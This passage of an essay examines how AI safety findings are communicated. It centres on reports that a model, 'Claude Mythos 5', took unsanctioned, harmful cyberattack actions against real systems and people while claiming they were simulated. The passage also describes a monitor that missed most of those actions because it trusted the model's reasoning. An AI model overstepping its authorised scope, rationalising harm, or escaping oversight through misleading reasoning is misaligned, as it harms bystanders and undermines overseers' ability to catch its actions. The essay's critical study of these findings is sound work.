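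The company says these findings only "weakly" suggest that the model's statements differed from its internal state, and it trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more. If a news report said that scientists had looked inside the model and found that it knew the truth, the report would therefore be relying on the weakest evidence in the assessment.

#### Success rates and comparisons

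The assessment gives a count for nearly every test, but not how often each method correctly identifies a motive, because nobody has known motives to check the answers against. AI graders classified most of the model's responses, and the researchers could not check them all. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage, and readers have good reason to do the same.

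Most of the experiments include a good comparison, such as the unedited transcript or a version with signs of a simulation, but the 19% figure lacks one. The natural control would be a test in which the systems really were simulated. If things were described as real just as often in that test, we could infer nothing about hidden doubts from the figure.

Repeating a decision can also show how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic found it notable that its newest model, the research model, stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions gave it a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if the same bias affected every decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does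 not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

#### What the account leaves out

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Its best lead is that it had removed some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it reached a legitimate barrier. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks of this kind scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version, on a scale where 10 is worst. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed.

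How much newer models have improved is also uncertain. In simulated versions of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse than these rates suggest.

#### What a reader may do differently

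Companies that use such models can state clearly what is off limits, repeat it close to the point where the model acts, and avoid treating the model's reasons as a safeguard. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%. For the research model, however, the monitor flagged actions only when it could read the reasoning, so it is worth checking a model's actions both with and without its explanation.

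The assessment gives ordinary users much less reason to change what they do. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and the models in the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get. A calibrated summary could read:

> In security tests that Anthropic thought had no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated and took harmful actions against them. Experiments suggest that it interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Readings of its internal activity are weak evidence that it had doubts it did not state. Anthropic has not found the root cause.

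### A second investigation and its headlines

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

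A different organisation reached a similar conclusion in a different test, which makes Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning more credible but doesn't confirm the weaker evidence about hidden doubts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree on whether the newer models' better behaviour came from improved training or from the models' awareness that someone was testing them.

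News headlines about the investigation varied in how much they claimed about motive. XenoSpectrum's headline describes what the model did. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) goes further but is fairly close to the finding that the model attacked despite acknowledging harm. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) adds an emotional quality that neither investigation measured. None of the three indicates how often the model behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

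### Do qualifications survive in the news?

Careful wording helps the public only if journalists keep it. Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated news often followed exaggerated press releases, but their study was observational, so it could not show whether better releases would help. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that several of the same researchers then ran with nine British press offices. The trial covered 312 press releases on health research and the 2,257 news stories that followed.

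The researchers randomly assigned each press release to receive one of two suggested changes, both, or only a trivial change of wording. The first change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. The second added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Press officers could refuse any suggestion.

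| Share of news stories with | Suggestion made / not made | Release had the wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The middle column preserves the random assignment, and only its difference in headlines was statistically significant. The last column shows much larger differences, but it compares releases that press officers chose to word differently, so other features of those releases may explain the differences.

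The randomised effects were small because many press officers refused the suggestions and many others were already writing carefully. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 40% of releases where the researchers had suggested them and 17% of the rest, a difference of 23 points. If about 20% of stories repeat such a statement when the release contains one, the suggestions should have raised the share of stories with one by about 5 points (0.23 × 20). The trial found a difference of that size, although it was too small to distinguish from chance.

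Coverage did not detectably fall. Journalists covered 53% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about cause and effect, and 56% of the others. Releases that were issued with such a statement got more coverage than those without one (66% against 52%), perhaps because they differed in other ways.

Even on the favourable comparison, four out of five stories dropped the separate caveat, while two thirds had a main claim that matched the evidence. The most important limit therefore belongs in the main claim. It is harder to drop from "Researchers traced some answers in one model" than from a story that says "Researchers traced a model's thoughts" and adds a caveat six paragraphs later.

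### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as how many people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

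| What the text gave | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or its source, whereas the verbal warning lowered both. Across the first four experiments, ranges did slightly reduce trust in the number (*d* = −0.15), but verbal warnings reduced it more (*d* = −0.55). Neither had much effect on trust in the source.

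In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found a slightly larger effect on trust in a survey of 10,519 people using COVID-19 statistics, where a range may have lowered trust in the number a little.

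People should trust an uncertain figure less, so a small loss of trust in a number may be appropriate. It is more worrying that when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers did not see the figure as significantly more or less certain. They may not have known whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people is wide. "It worked for about one prompt in four" is easier to judge because the reader can see how often the method failed.

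These experiments support giving numbers where possible. But they concerned single statistics rather than the limits of a research method, and they measured trust but not reliance, so they can't show whether a reader who sees "one in four" will be better at rejecting a model's wrong advice.

### The IPCC's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. It rates its confidence in a finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. When it can estimate a probability, it uses a second set of terms, in which "very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" means 66–100% and "unlikely" means 0–33%.

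Interpretability researchers could, like the IPCC, distinguish how often something happens from how sure they are about it. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas affects its answer about Dallas deserves high confidence, because changing that representation changed the answer. The claim that circuit tracing works for about a quarter of prompts deserves less, because it is one team's estimate of its own success, which the team found difficult to quantify. The IPCC's confidence scale would suit the field as a whole less well, because the IPCC assesses many independent studies, while a finding about a commercial model often comes only from its developer.

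Defining a term does not ensure that readers understand it as intended. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people differ considerably in how they interpret terms such as "likely". David Budescu and colleagues found that people asked to put numbers on sentences from IPCC reports generally read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the range beside the term helped. Anthropic's "weakly suggests" has no published definition, so one reader may take it to mean a 20% chance that the model had hidden doubts and another may take it to mean 60%.

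### Objections

The press-release trial largely supports the objection that people ignore separate caveats, but not that they ignore the wording of the main claim. Writers can leave out qualifications that don't affect the conclusion. Readers of a story about the Dallas prompt need to know that the method usually fails, but not how the researchers grouped features.

Another objection is that qualifications bury real progress, and they can if writers add "may" to everything. But the trial's standard required strong wording for strong evidence, and a calibrated account of the Dallas experiment is more impressive than a vague statement that AI might reason in steps. Qualifications also help readers recognize later progress. If a future method works for three quarters of prompts, readers who were told the problem was already solved won't understand the improvement over one in four.

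The hardest objection to answer is that developers have an interest in the wording. In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the model, the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the model. Admitting faults can serve a company's interests too. In September, Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing models as a reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in AI development. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are reasons to want outside checks.

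The terms of those checks matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluation organisation METR, reviewed a different Anthropic report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. They say that it redacted nothing, and that they made only minor changes in response to its feedback and changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers may still write differently when they know that a company can stop publication. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information.

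### Questions for a judge, official or manager

Someone who has to act on a claim about a model's internals can begin with five questions.

1. **Did anyone examine this decision, or only similar ones?** A judge who is hearing a dispute about one rejected application needs evidence that the mechanism operated in that case.
2. **What did the researchers change, and what happened?** If they changed nothing, they may have found information that the model never used.
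3. **How often does the method fail, and would it have found a fault if there was one?** An official who receives a clean safety report should ask for the detection rate on models with known faults, and for the rate of false alarms.
4. **Who checked the result, and could the developer stop them from publishing?** An outside check is worth more if the reviewers had access to the model and control over their own conclusions.
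5. **What would we do differently if we had never heard this explanation?** If a manager would now check fewer of the model's answers, the reason should be evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.
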